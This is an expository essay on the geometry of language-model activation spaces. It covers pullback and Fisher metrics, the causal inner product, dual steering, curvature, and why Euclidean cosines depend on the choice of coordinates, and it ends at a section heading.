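# Measuring the geometry of neural network activation spaces, and whether it changes with task and coordination demands

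## What a metric on activation space is, and what makes it flat or curved

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms until the last layer turns it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and a layer's activation space is the vector space that contains its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a single running vector called the residual stream, which typically contains several thousand numbers. Each layer uses this vector to compute an update, then adds the update to it.

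Interpretability researchers, who study what these vectors encode, often work with distances and angles. They look for inputs with nearby activations, compute the cosine of the angle between two directions, or change the model's behaviour by pushing an activation along a direction while the model runs, which they call steering. They nearly always use the Euclidean formula, in which distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. Infinitely many other formulas are possible, and a metric is the mathematical object that specifies which one is used.

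### Inner products, metrics and the Jacobian

An inner product takes two vectors and returns a number, and we can use these numbers to compute lengths and angles. The Euclidean inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Every other inner product on the same space corresponds to a symmetric matrix G that gives each nonzero vector a positive length. The inner product of u and v is u'Gv, where u' is the column vector u written as a row, and the squared length of v is v'Gv.

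A metric assigns a matrix G(h) to each point h, and the matrix can vary from point to point. A small step v from h has squared length v'G(h)v. To measure a long path, one cuts it into tiny steps, measures each with the matrix at its starting point, and adds up the lengths. A geodesic is a locally shortest path, meaning that no small detour makes it shorter. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes steering in these terms. The usual method adds increasing multiples of a fixed vector, which moves an activation along a straight line, and straight lines are the geodesics of the identity matrix. So anyone who steers this way has picked a metric, probably without meaning to.

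Suppose a later part of the network computes F(h), called the readout, from the activation h. The Jacobian J of F at h is the matrix whose entries give the change in each output coordinate per unit change in each input coordinate, so a small step v from h changes F(h) by about Jv. If the downstream space has a metric H, one can measure v by the length of the change it causes there, whose square is v'J'HJv. The matrix J'HJ is then a metric on the earlier space, called the pullback metric. For example, if the readout doubles the first of two coordinates and keeps the second, J is diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With Euclidean distance downstream, the pullback metric is diag(4, 1).

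### Why a list of numbers has no metric of its own

Suppose a network has activations a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (3, 0). The Euclidean distance from a is about 1.4 to b and 2 to c, so b is nearer to a. If we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by ten and divide the next layer's weights on that coordinate by ten, the next layer's output and the network's predictions don't change. But b is now at (0, 10), about 10 away from a, so c is nearer to a.

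Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training doesn't determine an inner product for the last step of a language model, where the probability of a word depends on the product of a context vector and a word vector. If you apply any invertible matrix A to the word vectors and the inverse transpose of A to the context vectors, every product stays the same, and so do the probabilities, which are all that training depends on. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, makes the same point about hidden layers, because one can transform a layer by any invertible matrix and compensate downstream. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) also concludes that the Euclidean inner product gives no geometry independent of the parameterization,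 and that choosing a better inner product takes additional principles.

Those principles must come from outside the coordinates. One source is the model's predictions, which have a standard metric, the Fisher metric, that can be pulled back to activation space through the Jacobian. A metric on a later layer can be pulled back in the same way. Another source is the distribution of activations. Wurgaft and colleagues define a density metric that multiplies the identity matrix by a factor that is small where activations are common and large where they are rare, so that geodesics stay in dense regions.

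Even a good principle may not fully determine the metric. Park and colleagues require that concepts that can vary independently, such as a noun's language and its gender (king, queen, roi, reine), be orthogonal. In d dimensions a symmetric matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries and the requirement supplies d(d−1)/2 constraints, which leaves d degrees of freedom. Park and colleagues set these by convention and arrive at the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors, a constant and non-Euclidean metric. However, random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and rescaling by an inverse covariance can make them more so. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this weakens the evidence. That seems right, because finding two concepts orthogonal under such a metric is weak evidence unless random directions are not orthogonal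 under it.

### Which changes of coordinates leave a representation the same

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which only some are. Park and colleagues had earlier distinguished three readings of the hypothesis. In the first, pairs such as man–woman and king–queen differ by vectors in one shared subspace. In the second, a linear probe, meaning a weighted sum of the coordinates, can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector can change the concept.

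Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that such a claim is incomplete until its author specifies which changes of coordinates count as only changes of description. The author does this by naming a group, which is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, and specifying how it acts on the objects in question. The largest group they consider is the affine group, which allows any invertible matrix plus a shift. It keeps straight lines straight and preserves the dimension of a subspace, but it can change lengths and angles. The similarity group allows only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling, so it preserves cosines and the order of nearest neighbours. The isometry group allows the same transformations except rescaling, so it also preserves distances.

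We can grade ordinary findings by which changes of coordinates leave them true. "These activations span five dimensions" stays true under every affine change. "These two directions are nearly orthogonal" stays true only under similarities, and "a push of four units flips the answer" only under isometries. Yao and colleagues observe that none of the usual formulations of the hypothesis requires an inner product, but much of the common evidence for them (cosines, explained variance, the size of an intervention) does.

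Probes and steering vectors are easy to confuse because both are lists of d numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. Under the tenfold stretch above, the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10), while a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (1, 0.1) to return the same scores. The cosine between them drops from 1 to about 0.2, even though the model has not changed. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into steering vectors that is consistent under every invertible change of coordinates is the one that sends every probe to zero. Choosing an inner product gives a nonzero rule, but it is consistent only under changes of coordinates that preserve that inner product.

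An investigator can't pick whichever group of transformations is convenient, because a claim about the function a network computes must hold under any change to the weights that preserves that function. In an attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between token positions, scores are products of query and key vectors. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the scores unchanged. Rotary position encodings, a common way of marking word order, restrict which matrices work, but those that remain can still change cosines. Yao and colleagues apply this point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can make KeyDiff discard different tokens. They replace cosine similarity with (k₁−k₂)'Ω(k₁−k₂), where Ω is the average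 of qq' over the queries q that the model produces. This is the mean squared change in attention score from swapping one key for the other, and it stays the same when the weights are rewritten this way.

The residual stream allows less freedom, and here the case against Euclidean distance is weaker than the tenfold stretch suggests. Many transformers pass the stream through RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its Euclidean length (up to a constant) before the next layer reads it. Stretching one coordinate changes that length in a way that no adjustment of the neighbouring weights can undo. Rotation preserves the length, and *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can rotate the stream of an RMSNorm transformer, adjust the weights, and keep exactly the same function. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023)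 reports that rotating every matrix in a model of this kind changed its loss by less than the variation between random seeds. Picozzi's freedom to apply any invertible matrix is therefore a freedom to express the same function differently, adding compensating operations where necessary. Whether the result still counts as the same representation depends, again, on which group of transformations one allows.

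Details of the normalization layer narrow the freedom further. The older LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). RMSNorm usually comes with a learned multiplier for each coordinate. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that with these multipliers left in place, one can generally only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. Full rotations require absorbing the multipliers into the neighbouring weights.

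Training can also single out particular axes. Elhage and colleagues found a few coordinates with extreme values in a 200-million-parameter model. After ruling out normalisation and rounding error, they suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales updates coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains the suspicion. If you rotate the parameters before training and rotate them back afterward, plain gradient descent yields the same model, but Adam yields a different one. In contrast, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that small transformers from separate training runs compute the same function in coordinates that differ by what looks like a random rotation.

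Rotations preserve Euclidean lengths and angles, so Euclidean geometry in the residual stream is well defined under the architecture's symmetries, but this doesn't make it a good guide to how the model responds to a step in activation space. Metrics computed from predictions or covariances are also well defined, because their matrices rotate with the activations. Yao and colleagues also consider the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about those weights. They accept this, but add that anyone making a broader claim should first show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

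### Four metrics in two dimensions

When the metric is the identity matrix at every point, a step of (3, 4) has length 5 wherever it starts. Geodesics are straight lines, and rotating a step doesn't change its length.

Under the metric given by the matrix diag(4, 1), a unit step along the first axis is twice as long as a unit step along the second. A metric is anisotropic if equal coordinate steps in different directions have different lengths. This metric also changes angles. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular under the identity, but here the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Geodesics are still straight lines, though, and replacing the first coordinate x with 2x turns the matrix back into the identity. A metric is flat if some choice of coordinates makes it constant, at least in a patch around each point. Any constant metric is therefore flat, even if it is anisotropic,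 and that includes the inverse covariance of Park and colleagues.

Polar coordinates describe a point in the plane by its distance r from the centre and an angle θ, and the metric is diag(1, r²). The length of a coordinate step can therefore depend on where it is taken. A turn of 0.1 radians has length 0.1 at r = 1 and length 1 at r = 10. If two points at r = 1 are a quarter turn apart, the path between them that holds r fixed has length about 1.57. The geodesic is the straight chord, which has length 1.41. It looks bent on a chart of r against θ because r falls to 0.71 at its midpoint. Converting to x = r cos θ and y = r sin θ gives back the identity matrix, so this metric is flat as well.

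On a sphere of radius 1, let θ be the distance from the north pole, measured along the surface, and φ the longitude. The metric is diag(1, sin²θ). Near the pole, sin θ is almost θ, so the metric is close to the plane's metric in polar coordinates. The difference grows farther out. A circle of radius 1 in the plane has circumference 6.28, while the points at distance 1 from the pole form a circle of circumference 5.29. A triangle with one corner at the pole and two on the equator, a quarter turn apart, has three right angles. Changing coordinates relabels the points but doesn't change these lengths and angles, so no coordinates make the metric constant.

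| Metric | Directions differ in cost | Cost varies from place to place | Curved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | no | no | no |
| diag(4, 1) | yes | no | no |
| diag(1, r²), polar coordinates | yes, except at r = 1 | yes | no |
| diag(1, sin²θ), unit sphere | yes, except on the equator | yes | yes |

Whether a metric varies by direction or place depends on the coordinates, as the doubling and the polar conversion show, but whether it is curved does not. A report of anisotropy is therefore incomplete unless it states the coordinates or reference metric used. The length of a step can also vary by place without varying by direction, as in the density metric, which multiplies the identity by a single number at each point.

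If a map F between two spaces of the same dimension has an invertible Jacobian J, and distance in the target space is Euclidean, then the pullback metric J'J is flat, because it becomes the identity when F's outputs are used as coordinates. *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics* (2026) builds a metric of this kind for audio from a trained adapter with as many outputs as inputs, and describes the adapter as injecting "spatially varying curvature". The metric does vary from place to place, but it is flat wherever the adapter's Jacobian is invertible.

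*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) models residual-stream vectors as points on a sphere, because vectors at a given layer have nearly the same length across inputs. It steers only their direction and restores their length afterwards, using arccos(x'y) as the distance between unit vectors x and y. The curvature comes from the choice to move only along the sphere, since the full activation space is flat under the Euclidean metric.

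### Intrinsic and extrinsic curvature

Extrinsic curvature is the bending of a curve or surface inside a larger space, such as the bend of a circle drawn on paper. Intrinsic curvature can be detected from distances measured within the space itself. A sphere has it, because a circle drawn on a sphere has a circumference shorter than 2π times its radius, measured along the surface. A circle has no intrinsic curvature, because if its points are labelled by the distance travelled along it, the metric is the constant 1. The same labelling works for every smooth curve, so anything one-dimensional is intrinsically flat. A rolled-up sheet of paper is a two-dimensional example, since it bends in the room but rolling it doesn't stretch anything drawn on it.

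In a well-known example, a model is asked which day comes some number of days after another, and its activations fall in order around a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists such loops as counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis, though Yao and colleagues think a two-dimensional plane still counts as linear if single directions aren't required.

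Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each answer and fitted a smooth curve, an activation manifold, through the averages. They compared distances along this curve with distances between the model's output distributions, also measured along a fitted curve. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages, compared with 0.89 and 0.36 when they used straight-line distances between activations. Some gap is expected, because on a perfect circle with seven evenly spaced days, three days are three times as far apart as one day along the arc but only about 2.2 times as far in a straight line. The result is good evidence that straight lines through activation space misrepresent how these concepts relate, but it is not evidence of intrinsic curvature, which a one-dimensional curve cannot have. Testing for intrinsic curvature requires at least two dimensions. They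 also fitted two-dimensional sheets for a grid and a cylinder that the model had learned from its prompt.

### Three things people call a learned metric

In one usage, the claim is that training produced the geometry. Picozzi tested this by training transformers and two kinds of recurrent network on eight pairs of artificial languages, matched in token frequencies and in entropy (how unpredictable the next token is). Switching the language recovered more than 99% of the difference in geometry built into the languages, and switching the architecture changed almost nothing. The work is a single-author preprint and concerns the geometry of the models' outputs, but the experiment suits the claim because it changes the supposed cause and holds the rest fixed.

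Other papers derive the metric from an encoder that the researchers train themselves. *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings* (2026) trains one on the 768-dimensional token vectors of BERT, an older language model, and derives a metric at each token from the encoder's Jacobian, J. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) also pulls a metric back through an encoder, so that moving off the activation manifold adds more length than moving along it. Such a metric depends on the encoder as well as the model, so two people who train different encoders on the same frozen network may get different results. Also, an encoder with fewer outputs than inputs ignores some directions, and J'J gives steps along them zero length. The first paper acknowledges that what it computes is not strictly a pullback metric.

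In the third usage, the metric is something the network calculates as it runs. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) treats the query and key weights of attention as a metric tensor, by analogy with general relativity. The analogy is loose because a metric must be symmetric and cannot give a vector a negative squared length, while the product of those weight matrices is generally not symmetric and can give negative squared lengths. RMSNorm is a more literal case because it computes a Euclidean length, but that formula is not learned in training.

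### What to settle before measuring

An investigator must first specify the layer and the place within it, because the residual stream and the keys of an attention layer allow different changes of coordinates. The metric also changes from layer to layer along the residual stream. *FishBack* (2026) gives the relation for a pullback metric, in which the matrix at one layer is the next layer's matrix with the Jacobian of the step between them applied on both sides, so mild distortions compound going back to the early layers. Park and colleagues' theory covers only the final layer, and Lee and colleagues warn against citing it for middle layers.

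The choice of readout determines which differences between activations the metric counts. In the weekday task, Wurgaft and colleagues kept the probabilities of the seven days and combined all other tokens into one extra outcome. These eight probabilities sum to one, so they can vary in at most seven independent directions. The activation space has thousands of dimensions, so the metric assigns zero length to nearly every independent direction unless the investigator adds a small multiple of the identity to its matrix. If the readout were the full vocabulary, many of those directions would have nonzero length without that addition.

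The choice of inputs matters too, because G(h) is defined at every point h in activation space, and a set of prompts produces activations at only some of those points. How an investigator labels the inputs also matters. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my" and "your" pieces reached 99%.

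## Measuring distance by the model's predictions at the final layer

At the final layer, only one calculation separates a model's activations from its predictions, so we can derive the Fisher metric there by hand. The model has a context vector λ for the current position and an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The product λ'γ(y) is the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

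P(y) = exp(λ'γ(y) − A(λ)), where A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ'γ(y)), summed over the vocabulary.

The unembedding vectors are the same for every prompt, so the prediction depends only on the context vector λ. It therefore makes sense to treat two context vectors as close when they give similar predictions.

### Deriving the metric

The KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a prediction Q is from a prediction P. It is the average of log(P(y)/Q(y)) over tokens y drawn from P. It is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value.

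Suppose a step v takes λ to λ + v. The logit of token y changes by v'γ(y), so the log ratio of old to new probability is A(λ+v) − A(λ) − v'γ(y). Averaging over the old prediction replaces γ(y) with its mean, which we can call φ. The gradient of A is also φ, so the first-order terms cancel, and for a small step the KL divergence is about ½v'H(λ)v, where H(λ) is the matrix of second derivatives of A. Differentiating twice gives

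H(λ) = Σ P(y)(γ(y) − φ)(γ(y) − φ)'.

The matrix H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when tokens are drawn from the model's current prediction. It is also the Fisher metric, so for a small change v in the final-layer activation, the squared length v'Hv is approximately twice the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the change.

The quantity v'Hv is the variance of the logit changes v'γ(y), with each token y weighted by its predicted probability. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the spread of the changes matters. H differs from one prediction to another because the probability weights change, while the unembedding vectors γ(y) stay fixed.

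Fisher lengths also stay the same under the change of coordinates that made the Euclidean inner product arbitrary, because that change does not alter any logit. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that when two models make identical predictions, and their vectors are varied enough to span the space, an invertible linear map takes one model's context vectors to the other's. Every cosine can differ between two such models even though their Fisher lengths match.

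### The same step under three predictions

An example vocabulary has three tokens, "friend", "father" and "mother", with unembedding vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A step along (1, 1) raises "father" and "mother" together relative to "friend", while a step along (1, −1) favours "father" over "mother". For the predictions below, these two directions are the eigenvectors of H, and each eigenvalue is the squared length, under H, of a unit step along its eigenvector.

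| Probabilities of friend, father, mother | Eigenvalue along (1, 1) | Eigenvalue along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.01 |
| 0.01, 0.495, 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The first eigenvalue is 11 times smaller for the confident prediction than for the uniform one, and the second is 33 times smaller. The same small step therefore changes the confident prediction 11 to 33 times less when measured by KL divergence, or 3 to 6 times less when measured by length. For this reason alone, the effect of adding a steering vector of fixed size should vary from prompt to prompt.

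The relative lengths of steps in different directions also change with the prediction. At the uniform prediction, one eigenvalue of the metric is three times the other. The two are almost equal when "friend" is nearly certain, and they differ by a factor of 100 when the model splits its probability between "father" and "mother". So multiplying the metric at one prediction by a constant can't give the metric at another.

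### The causal inner product holds the metric constant

Park, Choe and Veitch use the inverse covariance as a metric on unembedding vectors and call it the causal inner product. They derive it by assuming that if you pick a word uniformly at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, you learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They specify a uniform draw because words in running text may be correlated in ways unrelated to which concepts can vary independently.

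A metric on unembedding vectors determines a dual metric on context vectors. If the metric on unembedding vectors has matrix M, multiplying those vectors by the square root of M makes the metric Euclidean. To keep the logits the same, we must then multiply the context vectors by the inverse square root of M, which makes the squared length of a step v equal to v'M⁻¹v. For the causal inner product, M is the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance), so the dual metric is the covariance itself. This covariance weights every token equally, as H does when the prediction is uniform. The prediction is uniform at λ = 0, where all the logits are zero, so the dual of the causal inner product is the Fisher metric at that point, extended unchanged to the whole space.

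Real predictions are far from uniform. LLaMA-2, the model used in the experiments, has 32,000 tokens, so a uniform prediction would give each token a probability of about 0.003%. In the three-token example, the constant metric assigns 1/9 to a unit step along (1, 1) everywhere, which is 11 times the correct value in the second row of the table and 22 times in the third. Along (1, −1), it assigns 33 times the correct value in the second row and a third too little in the last.

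The constant metric is simple, though, and takes little compute. One can compute it once from the weights, without any prompts, and its geodesics are straight lines. It also suits questions about logits, because differences between logits are linear in λ. Park, Choe and Veitch steer by adding multiples of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W to the context vector, where γ_W is the average difference between the unembedding vectors of pairs such as "king" and "queen". On prompts such as "Long live the", this raised the log odds of "queen" over "king" but left those of "King" over "king" roughly unchanged. With larger multiples, the top prediction changed from "king" to "queen".

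The odds between "king" and "queen" don't determine the probability of either word, since both can lose probability to a third. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to 28 contrasts between languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in *When Language Representations Interact*. Adding the corresponding vectors shifted the log odds for many concepts, but gave only limited control over the text the models generated.

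The main evidence for this inner product is that it makes separable concepts nearly orthogonal. Park, Choe and Veitch found this for most pairs among 27 concepts, and Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the framework to categories such as animals, with more than 900 concepts. The three-token example shows why near-orthogonality can result from the inner product itself rather than from the model. The inverse covariance there has 6 on its diagonal and 3 off it, which makes all three tokens equally far apart. Any three unembedding vectors that don't lie on a line would give the same equilateral triangle, so it carries no information about the model.

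Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, which weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it. The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the analysis of categories with emotion words and with lists of unrelated objects (one starts with toaster, penguin and jelly). Both gave much the same results as the animals. Words for joy were orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. A random, untrained unembedding matrix also reproduced the pattern.

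Park, Choe and Veitch make a comparison that this criticism doesn't fully cover. Under the Euclidean inner product, the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlaps with many concepts that should be separable from it, and the causal inner product reduces those overlaps. The Euclidean inner product still did reasonably well in LLaMA-2, but it failed in Gemma-2B, where the causal one worked. Marinov and colleagues look at the exceptions to near-orthogonality, which follow known relationships between languages. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separates French text from Spanish text. I think this is evidence of structure in the model but not evidence for the causal inner product, because the test uses only products of context and unembedding vectors, which are the same under any inner product.

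### Two kinds of straight line

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, let the metric vary. They start from the fact that the KL divergence from the prediction at λ to the prediction at μ equals A(μ) − A(λ) − φ'(μ − λ). This is the gap at μ between A and its tangent plane at λ. For a convex function such as A, this gap is called a Bregman divergence.

This geometry has two natural coordinate systems, the primal coordinates λ and the dual coordinates φ, where φ is the expected unembedding vector. In the three-token example, φ contains the probabilities of "father" and "mother", and λ contains their log odds against "friend". A small step v in λ moves φ by Hv, so H is the Jacobian of the map from λ to φ.

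A path that is straight in one coordinate system is usually curved in the other. Suppose the context "He is my" gives "friend" a probability of 0.20, "father" 0.79 and "mother" 0.01, and "She is my" swaps the last two numbers. At the midpoint of the straight line in φ, the probabilities are the ordinary averages, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. At the midpoint of the straight line in λ, they are 0.53, 0.235 and 0.235. These come from taking the geometric mean of each token's two probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one, which favours tokens that are fairly probable in both contexts.

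Park, Nief and colleagues compare the primal line to AND and the dual line to OR. They show this in MetaCLIP-2, which uses a softmax to match captions with images. At the midpoint of the primal line between "a black dog" and "a white dog", the model gives an image of a black-and-white dog a much higher probability than it does at either endpoint. At the midpoint of the dual line, it spreads the probability over the images that fit either caption.

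They describe dual interpolation as a mixture of the two distributions, and this description is exact in the three-token case. A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so in general no context vector produces the exact mixture. The dual midpoint is then the prediction Q that minimizes KL(mixture ‖ Q) among those the softmax can produce.

### Steering in the dual coordinates

A linear probe β for a concept gives a score β'λ, and people usually steer with it by adding a multiple of β to λ. Park, Nief and colleagues argue that β is the wrong type of object to add to λ. This is another form of the difference between probes and steering vectors. Their dual steering method adds β to φ instead, so each small step Δλ must solve H(λ)Δλ = εβ, where ε sets the step size.

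In the three-token example, the probe (−1, 1) gives the log odds of "mother" over "father". Suppose we start from "He is my" and steer until the two are equally likely. Adding the probe to λ follows the primal line above and also raises "friend" from 0.20 to 0.53, although we only wanted to change "mother" relative to "father". Dual steering follows the dual line and leaves "friend" at 0.20. Using the causal inner product doesn't prevent the rise in "friend". Its step, Cov(γ)⁻¹β, is the dual steering step with H evaluated at the uniform prediction, and in this example it points the same way as β.

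The method comes with a two-part theorem. The first part is that if a context vector minimises the KL divergence from the original prediction among all those with a given probe score c, dual steering reaches it. This holds because the gradient of that divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀), where λ₀ is the starting point. At a minimum, the gradient must be perpendicular to every direction that keeps the score fixed, so it must be a multiple of β.

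The second part, on side effects, requires stronger assumptions. The probe score must determine the probability of the concept everywhere, not just on the training data. The prediction must also split into a concept and everything else, so that every pair ("father" and "mother", "uncle" and "aunt") divides its probability in the same ratio. The KL divergence is then the sum of two terms. One is the change in the concept, multiplied by the probability that the starting prediction puts on such pairs. The other is the change in everything else. Fixing the score fixes the first term, so minimising the total minimises the side effects. If we reverse the KL divergence, the multiplier becomes the probability on the pairs after steering. Moving probability from the pairs to other words can then lower the total, which is how "friend" gained probability in the example.

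The method is hard to implement because the dual coordinates are averages of unembedding vectors, so they can't leave the region those vectors enclose. A long enough step along β reaches the edge of that region, and confident predictions are already close to it. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", H contains almost no variation between male and female words, and the equation for the step has no usable solution. Park, Nief and colleagues therefore solve (H + αI)v = β, where I is the identity matrix and α is 0.005, and take a step of fixed length along v. When H is small compared with α, v is close to a multiple of β, so where the model is very confident the algorithm begins with something like ordinary Euclidean steering. The added term also reintroduces some dependence on the choice of coordinates.

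Their language experiments use Gemma-3-4B, with context vectors from the first 256 tokens of 10,000 web texts. They built more than 300 token pairs for four concepts: changing a verb to its third-person, -ing or past form, and changing English to French. They used only starting contexts where the model's top three next tokens had at least 0.7 of the probability and all came from the relevant side of the pairs. Computing H over the full vocabulary of 262,000 tokens at every step would be too slow, so they used the 20,000 most likely tokens and 20 rounds of an iterative solver. Each run stopped when the target form's share of the probability on the pairs reached 0.9999.

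They measured side effects by the total probability on the pairs, the KL divergence of everything except the concept, and changes in the ranking of tokens. Both methods reached the target concept, but dual steering did better on all three measures, in both Gemma and MetaCLIP-2. The results are curves plotted against the target probability, with no summary effect size, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

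The size of the gain depends on the steering direction. The main comparison uses the difference between average φ vectors, which is natural to add to φ but odd to add to λ. In practice, people more often steer with the difference between average activations. With that direction, Euclidean steering often kept the probability on the pairs steady and the KL divergence low, although the ranking of other tokens could still change a lot. So I expect the gain over common practice to be smaller than the main comparison suggests.

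The theorem's assumption about probes also fails in their data. At the same probe score, contexts produced by dual steering typically had a lower probability of the target concept than natural contexts did. Dual steering still had fewer side effects, but the theorem can't fully explain why.

### Why "dually flat" does not mean flat

Information geometers call a Bregman geometry dually flat because it has two coordinate systems, each with its own straight lines. Park, Nief and colleagues note that neither set of lines consists of shortest paths under the Fisher metric. The metric is H in the primal coordinates and H⁻¹ in the dual ones, and both matrices change from point to point. The metric is flat in the ordinary sense if and only if it is constant in some third coordinate system.

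With three possible tokens, no flat map of the predictions preserves all Fisher distances, because the predictions lie on a sphere. If a small step changes each probability p by dp, its squared Fisher length is the sum of dp²/p. Substituting u = 2√p gives du² = dp²/p, so the squared length is the sum of du², which is the Euclidean formula. The probabilities add up to 1, so the three values of u² add up to 4. Since u can't be negative, the predictions form one eighth of a sphere of radius 2. Its corners are the three predictions that give one token probability 1. A sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r², so the curvature here is 1/4.

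We can check this from distances alone. Any two corners are π, or about 3.14, apart. In a flat triangle with equal sides of that length, the centre would be 1.81 from each corner, but the uniform prediction is 1.91 from each. (The context vectors fill an infinite plane, but under this metric its total area is only 6.28.)

The shortest path between "He is my" and "She is my" is an arc of a great circle. At the arc's midpoint, "friend" has probability 0.29, compared with 0.20 on the dual line and 0.53 on the primal line. The arc has length 2.37, the dual line 2.41 and the primal line 2.59. The sphere has radius 2, and its curvature makes little difference for steps much shorter than that.

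The curvature of 1/4 in the three-token example does not generally carry over to real models. Adding a fourth token at (1, 1) makes the unembedding vectors form a square, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" would if gender and language were perfectly separate. The softmax then splits into two independent yes-or-no choices with probabilities p and q, and H is diag(p(1−p), q(1−q)). H still varies with position, but the coordinates 2 arcsin √p and 2 arcsin √q turn it into the identity matrix, so the curvature is zero. In a model with thousands of dimensions and many more tokens, the curvature depends on how the unembedding vectors are arranged, and it can differ between regions and between pairs of directions.

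### Whether predictions are the right standard

The Fisher metric does not depend on what words mean. Its length formula contains only probabilities, so moving a little probability from "buy" to "purchase" covers the same distance as moving the same amount from "buy" to "sell", if "purchase" and "sell" are equally probable. The causal inner product was partly an attempt to build meaning into the geometry. Park, Nief and colleagues add meaning outside the geometry, by using another language model to sort the tokens into pairs before they measure side effects.

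Their experiments also don't test whether KL divergence is the right thing to preserve. Dual steering minimises a change in the next-token prediction, and all three measures of side effects come from that same prediction, so better scores show that the approximations work well enough to achieve the method's aim. Testing the choice of KL divergence would require an outcome that the metric doesn't define, such as whether people judge the steered text to have kept its meaning.

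Many systems divide the logits by a temperature before the softmax, which makes predictions sharper or flatter and so changes H. Park, Nief and colleagues had to restore MetaCLIP-2's training temperature to get the right distribution. An investigator who wants distances to reflect how a language model behaves in use should compute H at the sampling temperature.

A more serious limitation is that H covers only the next token. Suppose two prompts end with "sat down at", but one leads to "the piano" and the other to "the microscope". If each prediction gives "the" a probability of 0.98, the two predictions are close, even though the model may already encode which noun is coming. In the three-token example, two predictions that give the same token a probability of 0.98 are at most 0.40 apart, compared with 3.14 for two predictions that are certain of different tokens.

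This is not really an error for the final context vector taken alone. In a standard transformer, attention at later positions uses activations from the earlier layers at this position but never uses λ, so λ can affect later text only through the choice of the next token. A probe might still find the piano in λ, but the network makes no further use of it there. The error is to treat distance between final context vectors as distance between the model's states. A measurement that counts what the model has prepared for later tokens has to start from an earlier layer and include predictions at later positions.

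## Carrying the prediction metric back to earlier layers

Most probing and steering is done in the middle of a network, several layers before the prediction. Let h be the activation at one of these middle layers, and let λ = f(h) be the final context vector that the remaining layers compute from it. The pullback metric at the earlier layer is G = J'HJ, where J is the Jacobian of f at h and H is the final-layer Fisher metric. For a small step v from h, ½v'Gv approximates the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the step.

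The layers in between can make G much more uneven than H. In the example with the vocabulary "friend", "father" and "mother", an earlier layer might have two coordinates, a and b, which the rest of the network turns into λ = (a + 10b, a − 10b). When the three tokens are equally likely, a unit step along a has squared length 0.22 and a unit step along b has squared length 66.7. Because the network amplifies b ten times as much as a, the eigenvalues of G differ by a factor of 300, compared with a factor of 3 for H.

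### Computing the matrix for one prompt

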